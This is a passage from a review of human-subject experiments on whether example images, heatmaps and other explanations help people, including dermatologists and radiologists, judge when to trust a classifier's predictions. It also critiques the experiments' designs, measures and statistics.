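This is the same as accuracy in an accept-or-reject task. Overtrust was the share of all recommendations that were wrong but that people followed, and undertrust was the share that were right but that people did not follow. The three shares add up to one. Participants also rated how comfortable they felt with each decision and how helpful the explanation was. They could move a "trust meter" between −100 and +100 at any time.

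The examples came from both the predicted species and other species. A program linked every leaf to its nearest neighbours in feature space, then followed the shortest chains of links from the input, through leaves of the predicted species, to leaves of other species. The display showed the leaves along these chains in a grid, a tree or a network.

Participants saw the leaves either as grey photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the 14 measurements the classifier used. Each format also had a condition without examples, which brought the total to eight conditions. Everyone completed all eight, with 27 scored recommendations in each. Twenty of the 27 were right, so a participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 74%.

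All the displays increased appropriate trust and reduced overtrust. Yang and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Appropriate trust rose by 0.84 and overtrust fell by 1.01, both large effects by the usual standards. Undertrust fell by 0.41 when people saw photographs but did not clearly change when they saw charts. With the best displays, people made almost no bad decisions.

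Photographs did far better than charts on appropriate trust, with a difference of 1.90. Part of this gap comes from the leaf that people had to judge, which was shown in the same format as the examples. People who saw only charts never saw the leaf itself, although the charts showed more faithfully what the classifier used.

The layout hardly affected decisions when the leaves appeared as photographs, although people found the grid most helpful. With charts, most people still preferred the grid but made better decisions with the tree.

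The paper also reports that people with the classifier and explanations did much better than people alone or the classifier alone. The experiment doesn't support the comparison with people alone, because participants saw the classifier's recommendation even in the conditions without examples.

### Why examples helped with leaves but not with digits

Participants in the leaf study received much more useful information than those in the digit studies, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. They saw leaves of rival species, so when a recommendation was wrong, they often saw a better match as well. In the digit studies, the neighbours served to explain the network's label. The bird experiment with rival classes found a similar advantage, although its rival images also led people to reject more correct labels.

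How much examples help also depends on how familiar people are with the material. People who can already read a digit gain little from examples, and the neighbours can only make an obvious mistake look more excusable. Most people can't identify a leaf, so they can learn much more from labelled pictures. But examples don't guarantee that people will spot errors in unfamiliar material. In the Kannada results, novices shown three nearest neighbours still missed most errors.

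The leaf study also gave people feedback after every decision, which taught them how the species differed and how to read the display. People got the same feedback when they saw no examples, so it can't explain the whole effect, but it may have made the examples more useful. The trust meter moved much more after feedback than before it, especially with charts, so people relied heavily on being told the answer. A birdwatcher rarely gets such feedback. Nobody has tested the leaf displays without feedback or without the rival species, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

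Finally, the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted people's decisions, whereas the other study used ratings, and people can rate an error as somewhat less incorrect and still reject it.

### How examples might reduce over-reliance

The most detailed account of how people use examples comes from a study that used tables and text, not images. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, many of them experienced in machine learning, to think aloud while they used an AI's advice. Half used a table of personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

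Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw bars or coloured highlights showing how much each detail or word had contributed to the prediction, which is the closest equivalent to a heatmap. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training examples, each with its correct answer and the AI's prediction for it.

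| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone, on these cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and highlighted features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and two nearest examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people and the AI together did better than either did alone (complementary performance). Highlighted features made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The samples are small, and the gain from examples over working alone was marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and just significant for professions (p = 0.04). People had also seen every case once before, which may have helped them a little with both kinds of explanation.

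Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some had their own strong opinion about the answer. Others disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the weight given to a person's age. Others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

Examples seemed to interfere less with people's own opinions than coloured words did. The coloured words drew attention away from the biography, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. Examples sat beside the biography, so people could form a view before looking at them. People sometimes also learned something new from the examples, such as what kind of organisation a person in a biography worked for.

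The clearest warning came from the 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong and people saw examples. The paper's counts for these decisions can be combined as follows.

| AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

Whenever the AI was wrong on both examples, its prediction for the case itself was also wrong, so this signal caused no false alarms in the study. But the signal appeared in fewer than a third of the AI's errors. For the other errors, people usually ended up with a wrong answer.

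Chen and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so people never got the warning that a misclassified example gives. The experiments with birds, dogs and everyday objects also lacked this warning, because they showed training images without the classifier's predictions for them. In HIVE, people likewise could not see whether the classifier had misclassified the source images, and they believed more than half of the wrong predictions even with ProtoPNet.

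A developer could easily add these predictions to a display of similar photographs, but image networks often label nearly all their training photographs correctly, including ones that resemble their later mistakes, in which case the warning would almost never appear. It would probably work better with labelled photographs that the network had not trained on, but none of these studies tested that on images.

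Highlighted words and heatmaps are also only loosely comparable. Highlighting words can keep people from reading a text, but a heatmap over a bird leaves the bird easy to see. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, GradCAM heatmaps barely increased how often people accepted wrong labels.

Participants' preferences did not reflect how much the examples had helped. Eleven preferred highlighted features, although seven of them had made better decisions with examples. Ten preferred examples and five had no preference. With only eight decisions per display, some of these differences will be due to chance, but people could not tell which explanation had helped them more. Chen and colleagues relate this to a tension that Buçinca and colleagues had described, in which careful thinking can improve decisions but make the experience less pleasant.

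### Telling people about a classifier's limits

A developer could also try to improve trust calibration by telling users in advance where a classifier fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study whose hypotheses and planned analyses were published beforehand. They asked 418 lay people in the UK to assess an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin lesions.

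Before the task, one group received only basic information. A second group also saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw both. The fifth group saw both and learned that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the AI's output for the same lesion.

Everyone then assessed 15 predictions. Each came with a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which showed how well the photograph fitted the AI's training data. Participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They also completed a general questionnaire about trust in the AI before and after the task.

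People who had learned about the AI's limits trusted its predictions more than those given only basic information (about 73 versus 67 on the slider). They also gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. Perhaps openness about its faults made the AI seem more honest, or people felt better informed. Trust among the groups that saw only examples of predictions did not differ significantly from trust in either of these groups. On the general questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with.

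It is less clear whether the disclosure improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the share of predictions that were right. For trust in the predictions, the two groups differed significantly in this distance on three of the six benchmarks. On average, the way the researchers introduced the AI explained only about 3% of the variation in calibration.

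The set of 15 cases that a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, measured as the distance between a trust rating and a benchmark. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI performed, but much of it may result from the measure itself, because the benchmarks differed between sets. If everyone had answered 70 every time without looking at the cases, their distance from the benchmark would still have depended on the set. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

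Average trust can also match average accuracy without helping users decide which predictions to accept. Suppose that 12 of the 15 predictions, or 80%, are right. One user gives every prediction a trust rating of 80. Another gives 95 to each right prediction and 20 to each wrong one, which also averages 80. Both users' average trust matches the AI's accuracy, but only the second user would know which predictions to reject.

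Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because the researchers never told participants which predictions were right, whereas the people judging leaves found out after every decision. Ratings on the three sliders were also strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so people seem to have treated trust and estimated accuracy as much the same thing.

The reliability score came from comparing each photograph with its nearest neighbours in the training data, but participants saw only the score. The study therefore doesn't show whether seeing the similar lesions would have helped people decide which predictions to trust.

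## Studies with clinicians

The lay people who assessed a melanoma AI in a study by Ventura and colleagues could not diagnose skin lesions themselves, so they had little to compare with the AI's output. A dermatologist can diagnose a lesion from the same photograph before seeing any advice. Clinicians also differ from the machine-learning experts in the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who knew how heatmaps work but had no special knowledge of the animals and objects in the photographs.

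Doctors who can diagnose unaided can use similar images as evidence about the patient as well as an explanation of the model. Suppose a network labels a mole as melanoma and shows a dermatologist four earlier lesions that biopsies confirmed as melanomas. If they look like the patient's lesion, the dermatologist has a reason to suspect melanoma, even if those images had no influence on the network. Better diagnoses with similar images therefore don't show that doctors have understood the classifier.

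The retrieved diagnoses can also reveal the classifier's answer. If a search covers all diagnoses and five of the six nearest images are melanomas, the clinician has effectively been given the label "melanoma". Clinicians may benefit from that label, from the cases as medical evidence, or from learning how the model works, and many studies don't separate these effects.

### Skin lesions and retrieved images

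The largest study of retrieved images in medicine found no benefit from them. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler and their colleagues, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Participants diagnosed batches of 28 close-up photographs of skin lesions, four from each of seven diagnoses. They judged each image first without help and then with one of four types of support:

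- the probability that a ResNet-34 network gave to each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- the four nearest training images from each diagnosis, found by cosine distance in the network's feature space
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing people the network's seven probabilities raised their average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither the probability of malignancy nor the similar images improved accuracy. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the study went on.

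Seeing what share of earlier human readers chose each diagnosis also helped. These shares did not depend on the network, so the probabilities probably helped by showing clinicians which diagnoses were likely, not by giving them insight into the classifier.

The image display always showed 28 images, four for each diagnosis, so readers could not infer the network's answer by counting. They had to compare the lesion with all seven groups and decide which it resembled most. By contrast, the dermatologists studied by Gassner and colleagues, who improved greatly, could have copied the most common diagnosis among their six images. The studies also differed in other ways, such as the number of readers and the size of the display, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of retrieved medical images comes from the label readers can infer from them.

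Even with the network's probabilities, individual readers did not outperform it. They scored 77.0%, while the network's expected accuracy was 77.7%. This was its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses on the test images, since each batch contained equal numbers of each diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues did find complementary performance when they combined the votes of several readers with the network's probabilities. These combinations were right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for groups of readers without it.

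Less experienced readers gained most from the probabilities. They changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained only when they were unsure, which the researchers judged by whether an answer took longer than usual.

In another experiment with 155 readers, the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that they favoured a wrong diagnosis. Compared with their unaided accuracy, the median reader gained 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered probabilities and lost 6.3 with the altered ones. Readers at every level of experience were vulnerable to the false advice. The experiment didn't include similar images, so it can't show whether such images would have helped readers notice it.

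The network was modest by current standards, and better features might retrieve more useful images. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a newer study with 41 readers on the same online platform, using the same pool of 1,511 test images. Researchers could repeat the retrieval experiment in this setting with a stronger model.

### Example X-rays alongside a diagnosis

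Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed example images together with the AI's diagnosis, whereas Tschandl and colleagues had shown similar images instead of a label. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 chest X-rays each, choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three X-rays with no help, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and four example X-rays.

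Other physicians had confirmed that the examples showed the condition the AI had named. The examples were meant as typical cases of that condition, not as the closest matches to the patient's X-ray, and none showed an alternative diagnosis. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays, and the last column of the table weights the published averages in that proportion.

| Shown with the X-ray | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All X-rays |
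|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis, which added about 14 points overall. The examples added about three more, and the heatmap added nothing. Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples worked best, but the 95% confidence intervals of the three AI displays overlap almost completely. When the AI was right, examples had a five-point advantage over the diagnosis alone, which by a rough calculation is less than one standard error. They also report 70% as the highest "overall" accuracy with examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Physicians who always copied the AI would have scored 67% on the whole set.

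The researchers also report that examples helped most when physicians had little confidence in their answer. In those cases, accuracy was about 30% with examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heatmap. Each display received only about 207 answers across all confidence levels, so these figures must be based on far fewer. Among radiologists who received correct advice, accuracy was about 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with a heatmap. There were around 50 answers per display in this group, so the gap between examples and the diagnosis alone is two or three answers.

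On X-rays that the AI misdiagnosed, physicians did no worse with its advice than without it. Solomon and colleagues infer that the physicians relied on their own expertise. However, unaided physicians diagnosed only 24% of these X-rays correctly, so some may have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, which would not have changed their score.

### Marked regions compared with a typical case

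Researchers can better test over-reliance by giving some doctors correct advice and others incorrect advice about the same X-rays. In 2022, researchers in the United States did this with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician examined eight chest X-rays, then received advice that they believed came from an AI. The advice was correct for six of the eight X-rays.

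The type of explanation was one of two factors the study varied. Some physicians saw boxes around the abnormal regions of the X-ray, which serve a similar purpose to a heatmap. Others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical X-ray of the condition the AI suggested, with a statement that the AI had found the two similar.

| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Time spent on right advice |
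|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 seconds |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 seconds |

Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right than on how it was explained. On the same set of X-rays, their accuracy was 59 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice when they saw a typical case, and 69 points lower when they saw boxes. This is strong evidence that they over-relied on the advice, even though they had examined every X-ray before receiving any.

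Boxes led to significantly higher accuracy than typical cases when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was slightly higher with typical cases, but the difference was not significant, partly because wrong advice was less common. Taking the averages at face value, typical cases would give higher overall accuracy only if more than three-quarters of the advice were wrong.

Two of the eight X-rays produced about 60% of the advantage of boxes. When the advice was correct, physicians identified a rib fracture 64% of the time with boxes and 46% with a typical case. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach has moved into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. This fits Müller's explanation of when heatmaps help. A doctor who has overlooked a small fracture needs to know where to look, and an X-ray of another patient's fracture doesn't show that.

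For physicians who were not radiologists, boxes worked better than typical cases only when the AI reported high confidence, whereas for radiologists they did so only when it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found confident boxes especially persuasive, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of typical cases with low confidence scores. But when confidence was low, the boxes were also less precise and the comparison X-rays less typical, so either the scores or the displays could have caused the difference.

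These results don't show that real heatmaps are better than real retrieved images, because radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison X-rays. A carefully drawn box may be much more accurate than a GradCAM heatmap, and a single typical case gives less information than several similar ones. No group received the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether boxes improved accuracy, typical cases reduced it, or both.

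### Similar cases without any advice

To keep doctors from relying too much on an AI's diagnosis, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, had an AI retrieve similar cases without offering a diagnosis. Ten orthopaedic specialists and six residents examined 18 X-rays of the spine and said whether each showed a fracture. For each one, they then saw the two most similar X-rays whose diagnosis matched their answer and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis, and could change their answer.

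Average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Of 288 diagnoses, 11 changed from wrong to right, 5 changed from right to wrong, and the other 272 stayed right or wrong. The reported test treats the first and second answers as if they came from different people and gives p = 0.53. A test based only on the 16 changes gives p of about 0.21, which is still far from significant. The researchers estimate needing around 6,000 decisions to detect an effect of this size reliably.

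They nevertheless describe one measure of the system's impact as significantly positive, based on an odds ratio. Applying the standard formula to their published counts gives an odds ratio of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.71. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so this measure doesn't establish a benefit either.

Doctors' confidence changed more clearly than their accuracy after they saw the similar cases. When confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Residents rated the cases as more useful than specialists did, but six of the ten specialists became more accurate and no residents did. As in the studies of preference, people's ratings were a poor measure of how much the examples had helped them.

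The researchers' examples show how similar images can mislead doctors even without a label. One X-ray showed a type of fracture that is hard to see on ordinary X-rays, and the most similar images in the collection came from patients without fractures. A doctor who trusted the resemblance might have missed the injury. In another case, the X-ray and its match showed the same rare type of fracture, so the match was medically meaningful. Doctors need to know which features make two images similar before they can tell these cases apart.

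### The wider record in medical imaging

Few studies with clinicians have tested examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of an AI for medical images. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, which include heatmaps, and 11 used examples. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

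Even the 11 provide little evidence about similar images. The review's table of methods lists ten uses of example-based explanations: five of counterfactuals, two of influence functions, two of ProtoPNet or a variant, and one of prototypes of learned concepts. The review also counts the spine study by Cabitza and colleagues as example-based, but omits the skin-lesion studies by Tschandl and colleagues and by Gassner and colleagues.

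The better studies of heatmaps found that they added little accuracy. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. About 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing the explanations were for the worse.

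Other studies in the review had similar results. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as explanations became more detailed. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI with GradCAM heatmaps to use with real patients suspected of having COVID-19, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect of explanations on clinical decisions. This overstates the evidence for explanations, because some of those studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeons' total gain as a positive result, even though most of that gain came from the AI's prediction.

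Ud Din and colleagues are more favourable towards examples, which they say produced the most consistently positive results, but their evidence is thin. It comes mainly from an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap and trusted them more. The review also wrongly describes the gain in the spine study as significant.

The evidence on safety has similar problems. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations affected how readily clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two reported an improvement, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the two favourable results comes from the spine study, in which the AI gave no diagnosis for doctors to accept or reject.

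Clinical tests of part prototypes are even rarer. Gallée and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes and scores for medical attributes with six clinicians. According to the review, these explanations made the clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Six clinicians are far too few to show whether medical training makes people less prone to trusting wrong predictions than the lay participants in HIVE.

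An older review of clinicians' trust, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found even less about examples. Of the ten studies it identified, those that tested examples used tables of patient data, not images. In one of them, 41 medical practitioners considered advice on prescribing chemotherapy. They found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations, but explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The review also reports a pathology survey in which about 70% of participants said that highlighted regions increased their trust, but this doesn't show whether they diagnosed more accurately.

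Recent studies have often compared explanations other than similar examples. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on different formats of explanation from language models, in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three ways of explaining how an AI had judged the spread of a cancer. One let radiologists check individual lesions, which helped them find local errors, but not how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. Showing a similar image of one lesion would have the same limitation.

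### Separating the label, the cases and the model

To find out what similar cases add, researchers need at least three groups: unaided doctors, doctors who see the label, and doctors who see the label and the cases. If A stands for diagnostic accuracy,

gain from the label = A(label) − A(unaided)

gain from adding cases = A(label and cases) − A(label).

Solomon and colleagues used this design and also included a heatmap condition. The spine study measured something different, the effect of showing cases without a label. Cases might help a doctor question a wrong label but add nothing when there is no label.

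Two further comparisons would show why the cases help.

| Comparison, with the same label in both groups | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Nearest cases against random cases with the same diagnosis | Whether similarity matters, or any reference image will do |
| Cases the model relied on against equally similar cases it did not rely on | Whether doctors learn something about the model |

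None of the studies described here made either comparison. Without the second, researchers can't tell whether retrieved images help doctors understand the classifier or are just a convenient reference for diagnosis.

The order of the displays can also bias the results. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a study in which clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They first used the image alone, then added the model's estimate, and finally saw both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the estimate, but the explanation always came last, so any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the explanation. Solomon and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the displays to X-rays at random.

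Researchers should also vary explanation quality separately from the correctness of the advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares textual and visual explanations, reports that explanations improved performance when they and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. The bird experiments showed that retrieved cases carry the same risk.

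Tschandl and colleagues provide the clearest example of clinicians learning from an explanation of a model. Using GradCAM, they noticed that the network relied unusually heavily on the skin around actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sunlight that can develop into cancer. The surrounding skin usually shows sun damage, which doctors may overlook because they concentrate on the lesion. The researchers taught 189 medical students to check for this damage, and the share of these lesions that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

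The students took the same test of 25 images before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But nearly all of the improvement in their total score came from the six images of actinic keratosis, and practice would probably have helped with other diagnoses too. The students did not see heatmaps during the test. Researchers had found a pattern in the heatmaps across the whole training set and turned it into a rule that people could apply without the AI.

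## Weaknesses of the experiments

### Stand-in tasks and real decisions

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a classifier's label or predict its output. A birdwatcher using the classifier, however, wants to identify the bird and may barely look at the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such stand-in tasks carry over to real decisions.

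Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. In the stand-in experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI. The explanations were examples for half of the meals (four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar) and a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

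| | Stand-in task: examples / ingredients | Real decision: examples / ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Share who preferred each | 62% / 38% | 37% / 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

On the stand-in task, people preferred the examples but were equally accurate with both explanations. When they made the decision themselves, they preferred the ingredient lists but overruled the AI's mistakes more often with the examples. The stand-in task alone would not have shown this difference in accuracy, and choosing an explanation by people's ratings on the real task would have meant choosing the worse one for catching errors.

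The examples seem to have improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious. When the AI was right, people were almost as accurate with examples (78%) as with ingredients (81%), and d′ works out at about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with ingredients. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and pictures of fries next to the plate of churros made the mistake visible. Meals are familiar, so this result is closer to the result for everyday objects than to the one for dogs.

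The paper doesn't say how often people without explanations overruled wrong recommendations, so the examples may have reduced over-reliance, or the ingredient lists may have increased it. The two experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and in the wording of the explanations, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Eleven people also thought aloud while making the real decisions. Like most people in the stand-in task, eight of them preferred the examples, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations more closely. The study by Chen and colleagues, in which people thought aloud about incomes and biographies, may therefore overstate how much attention people normally pay to examples.

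Participants' stated preferences in HIVE were also a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for participants to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they answered 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones, although they had believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their own scores.

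Researchers can avoid these problems by asking people for their own answer and scoring it. Accept-or-reject tasks are similar, but they still direct people's attention to the classifier.

### Simplified settings

Even a realistic task can mislead if the researchers simplify the conditions around it. An earlier study had found that explanations made three professional analysts more accurate at spotting fraudulent online purchases. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts under conditions closer to their daily work. They cut the share of fraudulent purchases from 50% to the actual 15%, let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and added two groups of purchases with sham explanations. They also replaced accuracy with the money lost through wrong decisions.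 With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, this comes to

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined + 3 × value of fraudulent purchases approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine purchases).

Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase therefore costs $300, and declining a genuine one costs $80. The 4 in the denominator stands for the purchase itself plus three times its value in expected later business.

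The analysts saw a model's risk score and, in most conditions, the six features that an explanation method ranked highest. The sham explanations listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Risk score added | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
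| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

None of the real explanations significantly reduced regret or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and two made the analysts significantly slower. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by over ten percentage points.

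Accuracy was a poor measure of the money lost. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, though neither difference was significant. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than participants in any condition, but would have let through every fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues removed all the simplifications at once, so we can't tell from their study which one produced the earlier benefit. Participants also saw all the explanations after the stage with the score alone, and the sham ones last, so practice may have affected their times. But many of the image experiments share the same simplifications. In the bird and dog experiments, at least half of the labels were wrong, both kinds of mistake counted equally, and participants couldn't ask an expert. Changing the share of wrong labels can by itself reverse a result. It moved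 neighbours from nearly last to first on dogs, and rival images lose their advantage on birds once fewer than about 29% of labels are wrong.

Sham explanations are easy to add to any of these designs. The 2021 experiment had one for heatmaps, the overlay that ignored the classifier, but none for neighbours, such as a second set of random images.

### Different classifiers in each group

In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the groups with and without explanations judged labels from different classifiers on different photographs. The researchers acknowledge that these differences may have affected accuracy on ImageNet, where people without explanations scored 5.8 points higher than people shown plain neighbours.

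A small difference in the kinds of mistakes the classifiers make would be enough to produce such a gap. Suppose people catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 40% of subtle ones, whatever they see on the screen. If 60% of one classifier's mistakes are obvious, people catch 70% of its mistakes. If only 40% of another's are obvious, they catch 60%. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, that alone changes overall accuracy by five points.

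The confidence scores also differed. A 45% score from a network's final layer can mean something quite different from 45% of 20 votes, but users saw both as plain percentages.

The 2021 experiment and the 2022 comparison of shown and hidden boxes avoided these problems because each used one classifier and one pool of photographs for all its displays.

Researchers cannot use a single classifier when the explanation is part of how the classifier produces its label, as with part prototypes. In that case, they could use only photographs that the classifiers label identically, and replace each confidence score with the share of test photographs that the classifier gets right at that score. But photographs that classifiers agree on are probably easier than average, so the results would apply only to those.

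### Debatable labels

Researchers need a correct label for every photograph to score users' judgments, and ImageNet's official labels don't always provide one. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium-difficulty photographs that users who were shown neighbours had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable labels. One showed a large spider on its web, and the official label was "spider web". The neighbours looked very similar to the photograph, so a user could reasonably accept the classifier's label and still be marked wrong.

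Debatable labels make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Suppose that a quarter of the labels counted as wrong are in fact acceptable, and that users reject 80% of truly wrong labels and 10% of acceptable ones. Their measured score for rejecting wrong labels will be

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%.

In the 2021 experiment, users shown neighbours rejected 63% of the labels scored as wrong on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but some of the official labels used for scoring are debatable, so these users may have done considerably better than that. Faulty official labels can also change how the displays rank, because they most penalise a display that helps people recognise what is in the picture. The researchers reported the share of debatable labels only for photographs misjudged with neighbours, so nobody knows how the other groups would have done with better labels.

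The 2021 and 2022 studies are harder to compare because they used different labels. For the 2022 study, the researchers switched to ImageNet-ReaL, a corrected set, because the original labels could mislead users, and they left out photographs that have no corrected label. The ordinary network's accuracy is 76.13% with the original labels and 83.04% with the corrected ones, which suggests that more than a quarter of its apparent errors were acceptable answers. People who saw no explanation scored about 73% on unaltered photographs in 2021 and 82% in 2022, and the corrected labels probably account for part of the difference.

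The bird photographs kept their original labels. It would be better to have several experts label every photograph before the experiment, without seeing the classifier's answer, and to drop any photograph on which they disagree.

### Screening out participants

Online studies need a way to exclude people who click at random, but the method can affect the result. In the 2021 study, the ten screening questions were mixed in with the others and used the same display. A confusing display could therefore have made people fail the screening and be excluded, which would make the display look better than it was.

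In 2022, the researchers screened people before the main test, then removed anyone who scored 55% or less on it. This excluded six people from the ImageNet experiment and none from the bird experiment. If each ImageNet group began with 60 people, as seems likely from the totals, three of the six came from the group that saw EMD-Corr's images with the boxes hidden, and one from the group that saw the boxes. Putting these four back with scores of 50% would increase the benefit of the boxes from 1.2 points to about 2.1. Removing six of 360 people would therefore have nearly halved the measured benefit, though it is small either way.

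Buçinca and colleagues used questions unrelated to the task, such as what colour the sky is. Such questions catch inattentive people without selecting for skill at the task. Researchers could also publish results with and without the excluded participants.

### Repeated answers and many comparisons

A thousand answers from 35 people contain less information than a thousand answers from a thousand people, because some people are consistently better than others. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person, then N answers are worth only about

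N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

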